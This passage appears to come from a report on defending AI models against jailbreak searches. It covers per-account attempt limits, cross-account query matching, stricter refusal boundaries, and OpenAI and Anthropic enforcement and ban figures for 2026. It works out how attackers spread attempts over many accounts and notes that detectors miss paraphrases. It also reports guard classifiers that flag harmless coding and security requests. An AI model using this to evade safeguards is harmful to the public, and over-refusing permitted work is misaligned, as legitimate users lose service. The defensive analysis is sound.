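| 5 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 200 |

An attacker with one account expects ten successes in 10,000 attempts, but only 0.02 if the account closes after 20 attempts. With 50 such accounts, the expected number rises to one, and the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Halving the limit doubles the number of accounts needed. The protection therefore depends on how hard it is to get new accounts. An attacker who learns from responses can also use that knowledge on the next account.

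Matching queries across accounts makes switching accounts less useful to an attacker. If the operator could recognize and reject 95% of the attempts, whichever account they came from, 100 accounts with 20 attempts each would yield an expected 0.1 successes instead of two. A detector for prompts may fall well short of 95% because paraphrases are hard to match.

### Enforcement by developers in 2026

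Developers can also make an account's refusal boundary stricter instead of closing the account. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes this option for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. If the chance p that an attempt succeeds falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 after an account's first 20 attempts, the expected number of successes in 1,000 attempts drops from 1 to about 0.12. A wrongly flagged user keeps access but will probably get more false refusals, which could lead to more rewording and more flags.

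OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also describes a safeguard that combines safety signals across conversations, which could help when a user spreads attempts over several chats.

Many people use these models through another company's app, and a single developer account may serve thousands of them. For risky biology and chemistry requests, OpenAI can block an individual app user's identifier. It asks the developer to stop blocked users from opening new accounts and warns that the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes temporary limits on access while the company reviews suspicious activity. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may sometimes flag legitimate security work.

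According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These figures cover all violations, so they don't show how many of the banned users were searching for a way past a refusal. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11% of the number of appeals. The share was about 3% in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025). The bans overturned in the first half of 2026 equal only 0.4% of all bans in that period, but some wrongly banned users may never have appealed.

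Enforcement during a search can't catch someone who already has a working prompt, because that person can send it once from a new account and leave no sequence to detect. The operator can still look for successful prompts in past records and train the guard classifier to block them. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which gives more users a reason to rephrase.
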